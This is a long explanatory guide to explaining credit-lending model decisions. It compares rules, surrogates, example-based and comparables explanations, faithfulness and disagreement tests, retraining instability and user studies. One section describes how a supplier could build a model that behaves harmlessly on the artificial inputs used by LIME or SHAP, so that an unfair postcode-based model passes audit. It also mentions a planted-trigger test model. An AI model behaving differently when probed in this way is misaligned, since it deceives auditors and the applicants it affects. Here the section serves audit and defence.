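The software has to divide features such as income into bands before it can search, and badly placed bands can also produce odd rules. The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations, along with heavy sampling and the possibility of finding no rule. Suppose one income band runs from 35 to 55. A rule that combined this band with the original debt and employment conditions would cover someone who scores 27.5 − 16 + 6 = 17.5 and gets the loan, so the software would have to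 add conditions that a better band would make unnecessary.

The other setting is a shortcut. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software for text picks the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, because short rules usually cover more. However, a rule with one condition, such as "employment at most 2", may well cover fewer applicants than a rule with two, such as "income at most 60 and debt ratio at least 30".

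### One rule or a model of the whole model

An anchor covers only the applicants who meet its conditions, which is a problem for the validator. One alternative is a global surrogate, such as the short set of if-then conditions that Arya and colleagues suggest learning from the black box's predictions. The lender runs the black box on many applications, records its decisions, and fits the conditions to those decisions. Fitting them to borrowers' actual repayment records would produce a second lending model instead of a description of the first.

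To check the fit, the lender compares the two models on applications that it didn't use to build the surrogate. The overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose the black box approves 900 of 1,000 new applicants and refuses 100. If the surrogate matches 895 of the approvals but only 55 of the refusals, it agrees with the black box 95 per cent of the time despite missing nearly half of the refusals. A surrogate that approved everyone would agree 90 per cent of the time. The validator therefore needs a separate agreement rate for refusals, and ideally for each group of applicants the law protects.

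Even a surrogate that passes a fidelity test may not match the model's decision for the applicant who wants an explanation. Before using a surrogate to explain a refusal, the lender should at least check that it also refuses that applicant. An anchor is usually better for explaining one person's decision, because its precision is measured on people who meet the same conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors partly because readers of a local linear explanation can't tell which other cases it applies to, while a rule includes the conditions under which it applies.

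### Neighbours, prototypes and influential cases

Example-based methods differ in what they explain. The nearest neighbours show how the lender treated people like the applicant. Prototypes show what typical applicants look like. Influential cases are the past records that most affected the model's score for this applicant.

To find neighbours, the software simply measures the distance from the applicant to every past case and returns the closest few. ProtoDash gives each prototype a weight, which shows when one case represents far more people than another. Run on all refused applicants, it might return a low earner, a high earner with large debts and someone who has just started work. A particular applicant may resemble none of them, so prototypes are better suited to briefing a new loan officer than to explaining a refusal in a letter.

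The lender can measure a record's influence directly by retraining the model without it and scoring the applicant again. If the score rises from 6 to 8, that record had lowered the applicant's score by 2 points. Testing 100,000 records this way would take 100,000 rounds of training, so software estimates the effects, and the lender should confirm the top few by retraining. Influential cases need not look like the applicant. For example, if a clerk typed an income of 400 instead of 40 for a borrower who later defaulted, the error may have lowered the weight on income for everyone. The developer needs to find that record, but showing it to the applicant would only confuse them.

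The similarity measure matters as much for neighbours as the distance measure does for counterfactuals. Suppose two past applicants each differ from the refused one in a single feature. The first has an income of £50,000, and the second has 4 years of employment. With scaled features, the first is closer (0.83 against 1). In points, the second is closer, because the extra two years of employment add 4 to the score and the extra £10,000 of income adds 5. Scaled features suit a reader who wants to see familiar circumstances, while points suit one who wants to see applicants with similar scores.

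When the similarity measure is bad, neighbours often get different decisions for no visible reason. This can happen if the software matches people on age and postcode when the model uses neither. The lender can test the measure by checking how often close neighbours get similar scores.

Showing real people also puts their privacy at risk, and removing names may not be enough. In a small town, there may be only one borrower with an income of 48, a debt ratio of 35 and 3 years in work, and anyone who recognises that person learns that they took out a loan. Rounding the figures helps but can make the example false. An approved applicant with an income of 52, a debt ratio of 43 and 3.2 years of employment scores 15.2, but with those figures rounded to 50, 45 and 3, the same person would score 13 and be refused. The lender should run the model on every rounded case before showing it, and label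 the case as altered. It could also keep real cases for staff who already have access to the files and give applicants counterfactuals.

### Comparables: tracing the steps from an example

Another weakness of examples, seen with the approved neighbour at the start, is that a reader who sees two cases that differ in three ways can't tell which difference mattered. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) borrow a remedy from estate agents, who value a house by taking the price of a similar one and adjusting it for each difference. Their software changes the known case step by step into the new one, tracking the AI's predictions along the way.

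From the approved neighbour to the refused applicant, the steps would be:

- income from 48 to 40: 16 − 4 = 12
- debt ratio from 35 to 45: 12 − 4 = 8
- employment from 3 years to 2: 8 − 2 = 6

The lower income is enough to take this neighbour below 15. In one of the paper's examples, a house that sold for $600,000 is larger than the one in question, in worse condition and slightly farther from the centre. Adjusting for size takes off $76,800, condition adds $2,800 and distance adds $44,800, which leaves about $570,700. A second house comes to $662,300 after its adjustments. The method averages the two, giving more weight to the more similar house, which gives $620,200.

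The software balances faithfulness to the AI against four properties that make the steps readable. Each step should change few features, no feature should change twice, values shouldn't reverse direction, and the steps should be of similar size. These properties don't determine the order of the steps. With the earlier 4-point penalty for a low income and a high debt ratio, the whole penalty would be attributed to whichever of the two changed second. Shapley values average over the possible orders, while the steps show only one.

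To test the method, Zhang and colleagues recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four displays: similar cases alone, or similar cases with a linear regression fitted to them, a single linear adjustment, or traced steps. The number of cases varied from one to four. For each item, participants gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value, so the researchers could measure both accuracy and confidence.

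People who saw the traced steps made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups. The regression and the single adjustment were no better than the unadjusted cases, though the researchers had expected the adjustment to help. Errors fell when people had two cases instead of one, stayed low with three, and rose again with four.

This is good evidence that the steps help people estimate a number, but weaker evidence that they would help with a loan. The participants were estimating the true price, which is closer to the loan officer's job than to the applicant's, and nobody had to work out what to change. The researchers also supplied the similar cases, and finding good ones is often the hard part. One of the five property professionals they interviewed objected that the in-between houses have no real market price. A lender would likewise have to make clear that its in-between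 applicants are hypothetical.

### Combining two kinds, and the cost to the reader

Comparables combines examples with counterfactual steps, but several of the 25 students in an earlier study called the traced steps overwhelming. If four comparable houses each need three steps, the six features and their price adjustments fill a table of 144 cells, some of them blank. In the larger experiment, people didn't rate the traced display as significantly easier or harder to use than the others, but they made more errors with a fourth case, which suggests a limit to how much they could take in.

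A second kind of explanation is worth adding when the reader has a second question, or when the first kind is likely to mislead them. Both conditions apply to the refused applicant. "An income of £58,000 would be enough" can wrongly suggest that income was the main problem. Adding "Your debt ratio and short employment lowered your score slightly more than your income did" prevents this. The loan officer might want to see a past case next to the attributions when one of the scores looks odd.

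The two explanations can also seem to contradict each other. An applicant who reads that income is the easiest thing to change but the least important reason may think the lender has made a mistake. The letter therefore has to explain that the first claim is based on the effort of changing a feature and the second on a comparison with an average applicant. When Xuan and colleagues showed people three explanations together, they found that leaving readers to work this out is risky.

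It is usually best to show the explanation that answers the reader's main question and keep the second one a click away. Students in the Comparables study tended to leave the detailed steps collapsed without being told to, but liked having them available. One student opened the steps for the first few cases, became convinced that the adjustments were sound, and stopped checking. This saves time, but the reader won't notice if a later adjustment is wrong.

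## Test the candidates against the model and settle disagreements

People who trust an explanation soon stop checking it, so the lender should look for errors before showing it to anyone else. Much of this testing can be done without users. The lender first checks that each candidate is faithful to the model, then compares the candidates with one another, and then retrains the model to see whether the explanations change. Counterfactuals and rules are fairly easy to check by running the model on the cases they describe. Attributions take more work because the lender can't look up the correct score for a feature such as income in a black-box model.

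### Deletion tests and what they assume

The usual check is to change the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output moves. There are many versions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight measures in one notation and find that they test three different claims:

- **correspondence:** the attributions predict or track how the output changes when the inputs change
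- **dependence:** changing the top-ranked features moves the output
- **retained support:** the top-ranked features are enough to hold the output roughly where it is

One correspondence measure is called infidelity, and lower values are better:

**infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²**

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input x, and s is the model's score. The product φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Suppose the change lowers the refused applicant's income by 2 thousand pounds and leaves everything else the same. The score falls by 1. The gradient of 0.5 predicts a fall of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its error is zero. The Shapley value of −5 predicts a fall of −5 × 2 = −10, which is a rise of 10, so its squared error is (−10 − 1)² = 121. The Shapley value is correct as a share of the 17-point shortfall,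 but infidelity treats it as a rate per thousand pounds.

Comprehensiveness removes the features an explanation names to test whether the model's output depends on them, and sufficiency removes everything else to test whether those features are enough to support the output. Suppose another lender deducts 6 points for a low income and a total of 10 points for a high debt ratio, short employment or both. An applicant with all three problems loses 16 points.

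| Explanation names only | Points regained if this problem goes away (comprehensiveness) | Points still lost if only this problem remains (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 6 |
| Debt ratio | 0 | 10 |

Income is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, which is the measure to use for an applicant who can fix only one thing. The debt ratio is better by sufficiency, which suits a validator who wants to know which single problem hurts the application most. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement unless it specifies what the explanation is meant to show, and that the choice of measure should depend on how the explanation will be used.

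They try this on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for American refusal notices. It groups related inputs into factors, uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and reports the factors that contribute most. The rules on notices support some of the procedure's choices and leave others open. The lender should at least run the deletion test for its own notices with replacement values from the group that the notice compares the applicant with. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of methods in deletion tests depend heavily on the replacement values, much as they did in the experiment with zeros and random noise.

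A deletion test also needs the model's score. The lender still refuses the applicant when any one of the three features is set to its average, so a tester who recorded only decisions would conclude that none of them mattered.

### Whether the measures agree

Faithfulness measures often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey describe tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly. A method that ranked at the top on one measure often ranked at the bottom on another, and some results depended strongly on settings that the measures' inventors hadn't documented. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

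A recent experiment on language models shows how much a method's test results can depend on what is being tested. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of altering those features. For a linear model, the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26) and hardly at all with their direction (−0.05). The model's own weights correlated more strongly with direction (0.41). SHAP could therefore help a developer decide which features to investigate, but not which way to adjust them.

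Correlation can also be high when attributions have the wrong sign. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Faithfulness Estimate, a correlation from −1 to 1 between the attributions and the change in output when each feature changes. Replacing each of the refused applicant's features with its average value gives changes of −5, −6 and −6, measured as the original score minus the new one. Gradient × input gives attributions of 20, −18 and 4. The correlation is 0.82, although two of the three signs are wrong for a comparison with the average applicant. With so few features, the lender should compare the attributions directly with the changes in score.

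### Scrambled models and known answers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a cruder test. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and explains the same case again. An explanation that describes the model has to change. Suppose the lender shuffled its weights so that income got −0.4, debt ratio 2 and employment 0.5. The Shapley values would go from −5, −6 and −6 to 4, 30 and −1.5. A method that produced the same chart as before would be describing the application rather than the model. Prototypes chosen without using the model would fail for this reason. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because a wrong explanation can change too.

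Synthetic models allow a stricter test because their builder knows what the explanation should contain. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small neural networks built by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and compares attributions with the expected scores. The table gives the average squared error for four of the tested methods. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random feature orders.

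| What the model does | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lets one feature cancel another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| Changes a feature's weight according to a yes-or-no feature | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| Responds to a value of zero, such as a heart rate of 0 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

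No method is best in every row. Gradient × input fails the last test because it gives a score of zero to any input whose value is zero, even an important one such as a patient's heart rate of zero. The gap between the last two columns is odd because both methods estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP may have used too few samples. Lee and colleagues instead blame the linear model it fits, but that model's weights are designed to recover Shapley values. A lender that gets poor results from Kernel SHAP should increase the number of samples before giving up on it.

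Lee and colleagues calculated the expected scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. A different baseline would have changed which scores counted as correct, so the expected scores aren't neutral either.

Their tests also showed that Captum, a popular software library, applied a normalising step to the wrong output in its version of DeepLIFT. On one model the average error was 62.9, and using the procedure in the original DeepLIFT paper reduced it to zero. Reading about DeepLIFT would not reveal this problem, so the lender should test the software it plans to run.

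Lee and colleagues tested explanation methods for text by training a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared. A score of 1 meant that all the attribution fell on the trigger. Removing one token at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, the best score was only 0.08. The first result makes token removal a sensible first choice for explaining the lender's "secure" or "insecure" label, though a model with a planted trigger is much simpler than one that classifies an employer's letter.

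The lender can build its own test from the formula with the 4-point penalty. It uses the formula to score several thousand invented applications, trains its usual type of black box on those scores, and explains the black box's score for the refused applicant. The attributions should be close to −7, −8 and −6. Before comparing them, the lender should check that the black box has learned the formula, because an accurate explanation of a badly trained model would also give different numbers.

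### Measuring disagreement

Several methods may pass these tests and still explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare raw values across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

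Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose a lender uses five features and two methods give these invented attributions:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −6 | +8 |
| Debt ratio | −5 | −3 |
| Years employed | −4 | +1 |
| Savings | +2 | +5 |
| Age | −1 | −2 |

A's top three features by size are income, debt ratio and employment, and B's are income, savings and debt ratio. The two lists share income and debt ratio, so feature agreement is 2/3. The other measures can be calculated from the same table.

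| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both methods include | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both put in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
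| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features in the same order | 7/10 |

A vendor could truthfully report 70 per cent agreement or none, depending on the measure. Feature agreement matters most for a refusal notice, because the notice is a list of reasons. A loan officer who acts on whether a fact helped or hurt the application needs sign agreement.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On tabular data, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed strongly. One would expect this split from what the methods measure. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. For news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 in most comparisons. For photographs, LIME and Kernel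 SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had 0.001.

### How practitioners choose, and two proposed cures

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements it appeared in, and gradient × input in 7 per cent. The most common reasons they gave were that one method had better theory or was newer (33 per cent), that its explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

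Trusting intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults, because a fault may be something nobody would guess. LIME's most useful result on the posts about atheism, for example, was that the classifier relied on the word "Posting".

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven had a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five (36 per cent) had no clear way to decide. Only two (14 per cent) mentioned measuring faithfulness. The often quoted figure of 86 per cent who chose arbitrarily or didn't know what to do therefore refers to 12 people.

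One proposed way to settle disagreements is to combine the explanations. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* describes a scheme that scores each explanation for complexity, stability and faithfulness, then merges their rankings, weighting them by those scores. This can reduce random error, but it doesn't help when the methods measure different things. For example, the refused applicant's income gets +20 from gradient × input and −5 from Shapley values, and the average of 7.5 measures neither what the first method does nor what the second does.

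Another is to train the model so that methods agree about it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

**(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two methods**

The two methods used in training were the gradient and Integrated Gradients. With λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between them on a California housing dataset rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, from 56 to 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and LIME. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

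The researchers worried that the explanations might agree because they had become meaningless, so they added columns of random numbers to the data. On electricity data, LIME put at least one random column in its top five for 11.8 per cent of predictions with ordinary training and 9.1 per cent with the new training. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1 per cent to below 1 per cent. The explanations had evidently not become meaningless, and any lender could easily run the same test.

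Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. It also doesn't show that the explanations are right. On the lending formula, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give 20, −18 and 4, but this answer would be unsuitable for a loan officer who asked why the applicant fell behind the average.

The lender can settle most conflicts by finding out what each method measured. It should write down each method's baseline and what replaces a removed feature, then repeat the comparison with the same settings where the software allows it. If the dispute is about a fact, such as whether more income would help, the lender can check by running the model with a higher income. If two methods still give different top reasons for the same question, the lender should drop the method that did worse on the known-answer test.

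### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

An explanation can be faithful to today's model and wrong about next month's, even if both models are equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, proves that no ranking of features can have three properties at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information:

- **faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher
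- **stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model
- **complete:** the ranking has no ties

"Complete" here does not refer to the property that makes SHAP's attributions add up to the output. The theorem also differs from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns what one can infer from a single model's attributions.

Suppose salary and household income rise and fall together in the lender's data. One training run gives salary a weight of 0.4 and household income 0.1, and another run does the reverse. The two models score nearly everyone alike, so neither is more accurate. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say salary. If the ranking is stable, salary also comes first for the second model. But a faithful ranking of the second model puts household income first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful for both models.

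The argument requires only two models that rank the features in opposite orders. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives another model that is just as good. In boosted trees, which are built one after another, the feature chosen first accounts for most of the information the two share, so the other adds little. In an idealised calculation, the first feature is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the second, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times. The measured ratio for the simplest trees was about 2, so the formula is only a rough guide.

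Correlated features can keep a stable importance ranking if one matters much more than the other. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in the ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. In Lending Club data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed places, because age mattered about three times as much.

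The researchers also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10 per cent of the models. This criterion is easy to meet in a dataset with thousands of pairs. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest. The researchers suggest that the true overall figure is even higher, but they give the survey's statistical power as 60 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another, so the suggestion deserves little weight.

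Most of the paper is about rankings for whole models, but the same problem can affect individual refusals. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43.2 per cent of refused applicants had a main reason that depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes retraining the model many times, averaging the attributions, and reporting a tie when the order of two features is unreliable. This differs from averaging LIME with SHAP because the averaged values all measure the same quantity.

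The number of models needed to put two features in the right order 95 per cent of the time is

**2.71 × noise² ÷ gap²**

The gap is the average difference between the two attributions, and the noise is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. The lender can roughly estimate both from a pilot of five models. With a gap of 0.02 and noise of 0.05, the required number of models is 2.71 × 0.05² ÷ 0.02² = 16.9, so the lender needs 17, or 68 if the gap is half as large.

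The lender divides the average gap by the noise over the square root of the number of models, and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. With 17 models, the result is 0.02 ÷ (0.05 ÷ √17) = 1.65, so the lender would still have to report a tie. It would need about 25 models to justify a ranking.

For tree models, the paper also offers a shortcut that needs only one model and compares how often the trees use each feature. On the breast cancer data, 94 per cent of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27 per cent of all unstable pairs. The paper's workflow treats a ranking as reliable if the shortcut flags nothing, which is too optimistic because the shortcut can miss most unstable pairs. Training at least five models is safer.

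When retraining, the lender should also vary the data as well as the random seed, since its next model will learn from new borrowers. With random sampling switched off, 50 runs of XGBoost with different seeds produced identical rankings. When each run used a different 80 per cent of the data, 45 pairs of features became unstable.

It also helps to separate instability caused by the model from instability caused by the explanation software. Repeating Kernel SHAP on one fixed neural network with different background cases made 11 per cent of feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87 per cent unstable. Using more background cases reduced the first figure to 4 per cent but could not reduce the instability from retraining.

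The paper recommends averaged attributions for refusal notices, but Regulation B requires the notice to give the factors that the lender actually scored, and an average over 25 models doesn't describe the one model that refused the applicant. If the lender instead makes its decisions with the average score of all 25, the averaged attributions do describe the model that made the decision. Shapley values are linear, so the averages of the signed values are exactly the Shapley values of the combined model. Otherwise the notice should describe the model in use, and the lender can keep the averages for general statements about what drives its decisions.

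### Explanations that a supplier has shaped

These tests assume that the model's supplier wants the explanation to be accurate. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations, including to make an unfair model look fair. The simplest way for a supplier to do this is to try several methods and baselines and publish whichever gives the most innocent reasons. Shanklin and colleagues point out that ambiguity in post-hoc explanations lets providers choose ones that are hard to contest.

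A supplier could also influence the explanation by retraining the model. If postcode and income are collinear and matter about equally, SHAP is about equally likely to rank either one higher after each training run. The supplier could retrain until postcode ranked low, then deploy that model with a perfectly faithful explanation. Training for agreement also shows that developers can deliberately alter a model's attributions with little loss of accuracy.

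A supplier can also exploit the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use. A model could score real applicants partly by postcode but switch to a harmless formula for impossible ones, such as a 25-year-old with 22 years of employment. An explanation built largely from impossible applicants would then describe the harmless formula.

An auditor should therefore ask for:

- permission to run the deployed model on inputs of the auditor's choice, including pairs of realistic applications that differ in one feature
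- logged decisions on real applicants, to confirm that the model under audit gives the same scores
- the explanation method, software version, baseline, number of samples and random seed
- the results of every method and setting that the supplier tried
- the number of models the supplier trained, how it chose one, and how the attributions differed among the rest

An agency may have commercial reasons to refuse all access to its model, but the auditor then has no independent evidence that the agency's explanations are true.

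### A pass-or-fail checklist

The thresholds below are suggestions for the lending model. The lender should fix its own before it sees any results.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Every attribution is within half a point of the planted formula's | Any larger error that more samples don't correct |
| Deletion | Changing the top two features to the comparison group's values moves the score more than changing any other two | Another pair moves it more |
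| Scrambled model | The explanation changes clearly | It stays nearly the same |
| Random column | The column never appears among the reported reasons | It appears in more than 1 per cent of cases |
| Repeat run on the same model | The reported reasons stay the same | They change with the random seed |
| Agreement | The lender can trace each conflict over a sign or top reason to a stated difference in settings, or has settled it by running the model | An unexplained conflict remains |
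| Retraining | Any order said to hold for future models scores at least 1.96, and the lender reports the rest as ties | The lender publishes an order from a single training run as if it were permanent |
| Outside check | An auditor can reproduce the explanation from the deployed model | The auditor has to rely on the supplier's figures |

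## Does the kind of explanation change understanding, decisions or trust?

These checks show whether an explanation is true of the model, but not whether an applicant will understand it or a loan officer will make better decisions with it. Matching the kind of explanation to the reader's question assumes that people do better when the two match. That assumption is based on a theory older than explainable AI, and researchers have compared the kinds of explanation directly in experiments.

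### Cognitive fit

Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing graphs and tables had conflicting results. A table suits someone who needs an exact figure, such as last March's sales, and a graph suits someone who wants to know whether sales are rising. *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022) calls the first kind of task symbolic and the second spatial. When the display doesn't suit the task, people have to convert the information in their heads before they can use it, and the extra effort makes their decisions slower or less accurate.

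In the lending example, the formula and the counterfactual can both be used to work out the same answers, but each makes a different task easier. A refused applicant who knows their score of 6, the approval line of 15 and the formula can work out that they are 9 points short and, at half a point per extra thousand pounds of income, need another £18,000. The counterfactual "£58,000 would have been enough" gives them the income they need without any arithmetic. A validator who wants to know how fast the score rises with income can read the rate directly from the formula, but with only the counterfactual and the two scores they would have to divide 9 by 18.

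The theory therefore predicts that the ranking of explanations changes with the task, a statistical interaction. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) makes a rival prediction. In its experiments, people predicted a system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or worked out whether changing the input would alter it. The researchers expected some tasks to be harder than others, but they expected the same features to make an explanation good in all of them.

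Cognitive fit is easier to see after an experiment than to specify beforehand. Visual explanations don't always suit visual tasks, for example. In the visual task reported in *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations significantly improved people's performance and visual ones did not. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), however, reports that heatmaps helped factory workers find defective products and radiologists find lung lesions, compared with the AI's score alone. A supporter of the theory could account for both results afterwards, perhaps by pointing out that a heatmap shows an inspector where to look. But a lender choosing an explanation needs to know in advance what the reader has to work out and which display would spare them that work.

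### Four kinds of explanation for the same eight loans

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) report the experiment closest to the lending example. They asked 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications described by eleven features. Most had little experience of such decisions. Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer each time, then decided eight more without feedback and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

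Each participant worked under one of six conditions. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83 per cent. The other four groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation:

- the three most similar past applications
- a bar chart of SHAP values
- an anchor rule with at least 95 per cent precision
- three counterfactual versions of the application

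Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they decided in advance to count a result as significant only if its p-value was below .01. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) The p-value was .035 for SHAP and .015 for counterfactuals, so neither result was significant. Comparisons between pairs of conditions found no significant differences either.

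The explanations may still have had an effect. The estimated odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times the baseline for SHAP and 1.5 times for counterfactuals. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 58 per cent of the time with SHAP and 60 per cent with counterfactuals, an improvement large enough to matter to a lender. But with about 48 people per group and eight decisions each, the experiment was too small to distinguish an improvement of that size from chance by its own standard.

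In an exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano then looked separately at loans where the AI was right and loans where it was wrong. The effect of counterfactuals on accuracy was 0.87 in log-odds (p = .0015), with a further term of −0.84 when the AI was right (p = .013). Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals help overall but can confuse people when the AI is correct. But if the analysis used wrong advice as its reference case, as seems likely from the labels, the effect was 0.87 when the AI was wrong and 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. Counterfactuals would then have helped people resist bad advice and made almost no difference to how they handled good advice.

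That would be the most useful thing an explanation could do for a loan officer. But the researchers got this result by examining several outcomes and combinations after their planned test of explanations and accuracy showed no significant effect, and results found this way often fail to replicate. The result still gives a lender a reason to include counterfactuals in its own trial.

Participants given counterfactuals also rated their explanations as harder to understand than participants given SHAP charts did. One wrote that the explanation was helpful "but hard to trust due to not knowing the mechanisms behind the AI". *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six explanations that varied in how they drew contrasts and how much they left out. Contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another, were not generally the easiest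 to understand or the ones people preferred, although researchers often argue that counterfactuals come naturally to people because they are contrastive. Preferences varied with the person and the situation.

The similar past applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, although they looked almost the same on screen as the counterfactuals, with both shown as three rows of applications with the differing values highlighted. If the exploratory result is real, the difference in effect came from how the software chose the rows. The counterfactual software searches for changes that reverse the decision, while the nearest past applicants may all have received the same decision.

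The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than the kind of explanation. When confidence was high, the odds that participants agreed with the AI were 3.4 times as great, and participants found the decisions easier. A lender may therefore need to give the confidence figure more attention than the choice between a chart and a rule.

### Ranges, points and house prices

Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior to the other explanations they tested.

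They recruited 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI. Participants received no explanation, SHAP scores, a single counterfactual house or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the AI's valuation by 50,000. Everyone went through the same three stages:

1. In 20 trials, they saw the house, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
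2. In another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict.
3. In 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI set the price or to do it themselves.

The table gives the results of the first stage as differences in error from the group with no explanation, on a standardised scale. More negative figures mean better estimates.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
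|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.097 | .163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | .079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below .05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the group with no explanation. But it led the single-point group by just 0.041, a quarter of its lead over the group with no explanation, and Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the kinds of explanation. Effects of the same size can easily produce one result that passes the significance threshold and another that just misses it. The lender still has good reasons to give applicants a range, but this experiment doesn't show that people understand ranges better than points.

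The first stage also probably did not measure understanding of the model. Participants estimated the true price while seeing the AI's figure, so they could improve just by staying closer to it. Predicting the AI's figure is a more direct test of understanding, and no group did significantly better than any other on that test.

In the third stage, the interval group handed the decision to the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. People in every group then relied on the AI more than half the time, presumably because they knew too little to decide on their own.

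### Earlier comparisons

In other experiments, different kinds of explanation have done best. According to Cau and Spano's summary, Wang and Yin (2022) compared two forms of feature attribution with similar cases and counterfactuals in a reoffending prediction task. They judged each explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. Among people who knew something about the subject, scores for each feature's contribution met more of these criteria than the alternatives did.

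Herm (2023) compared types of explanation in a study of medical images. According to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), "why" and "why not" explanations in that study were associated with less mental effort and better performance than explanations of how the whole model works or how to change its output. This fits the theory quite well, since someone classifying an image has no use for a list of changes to it.

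Röber and colleagues also list a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues among the studies that found no objective gain in understanding from single counterfactuals. Haag criticizes that study and others like it for comparing kinds of explanation without considering how well each suited the task.

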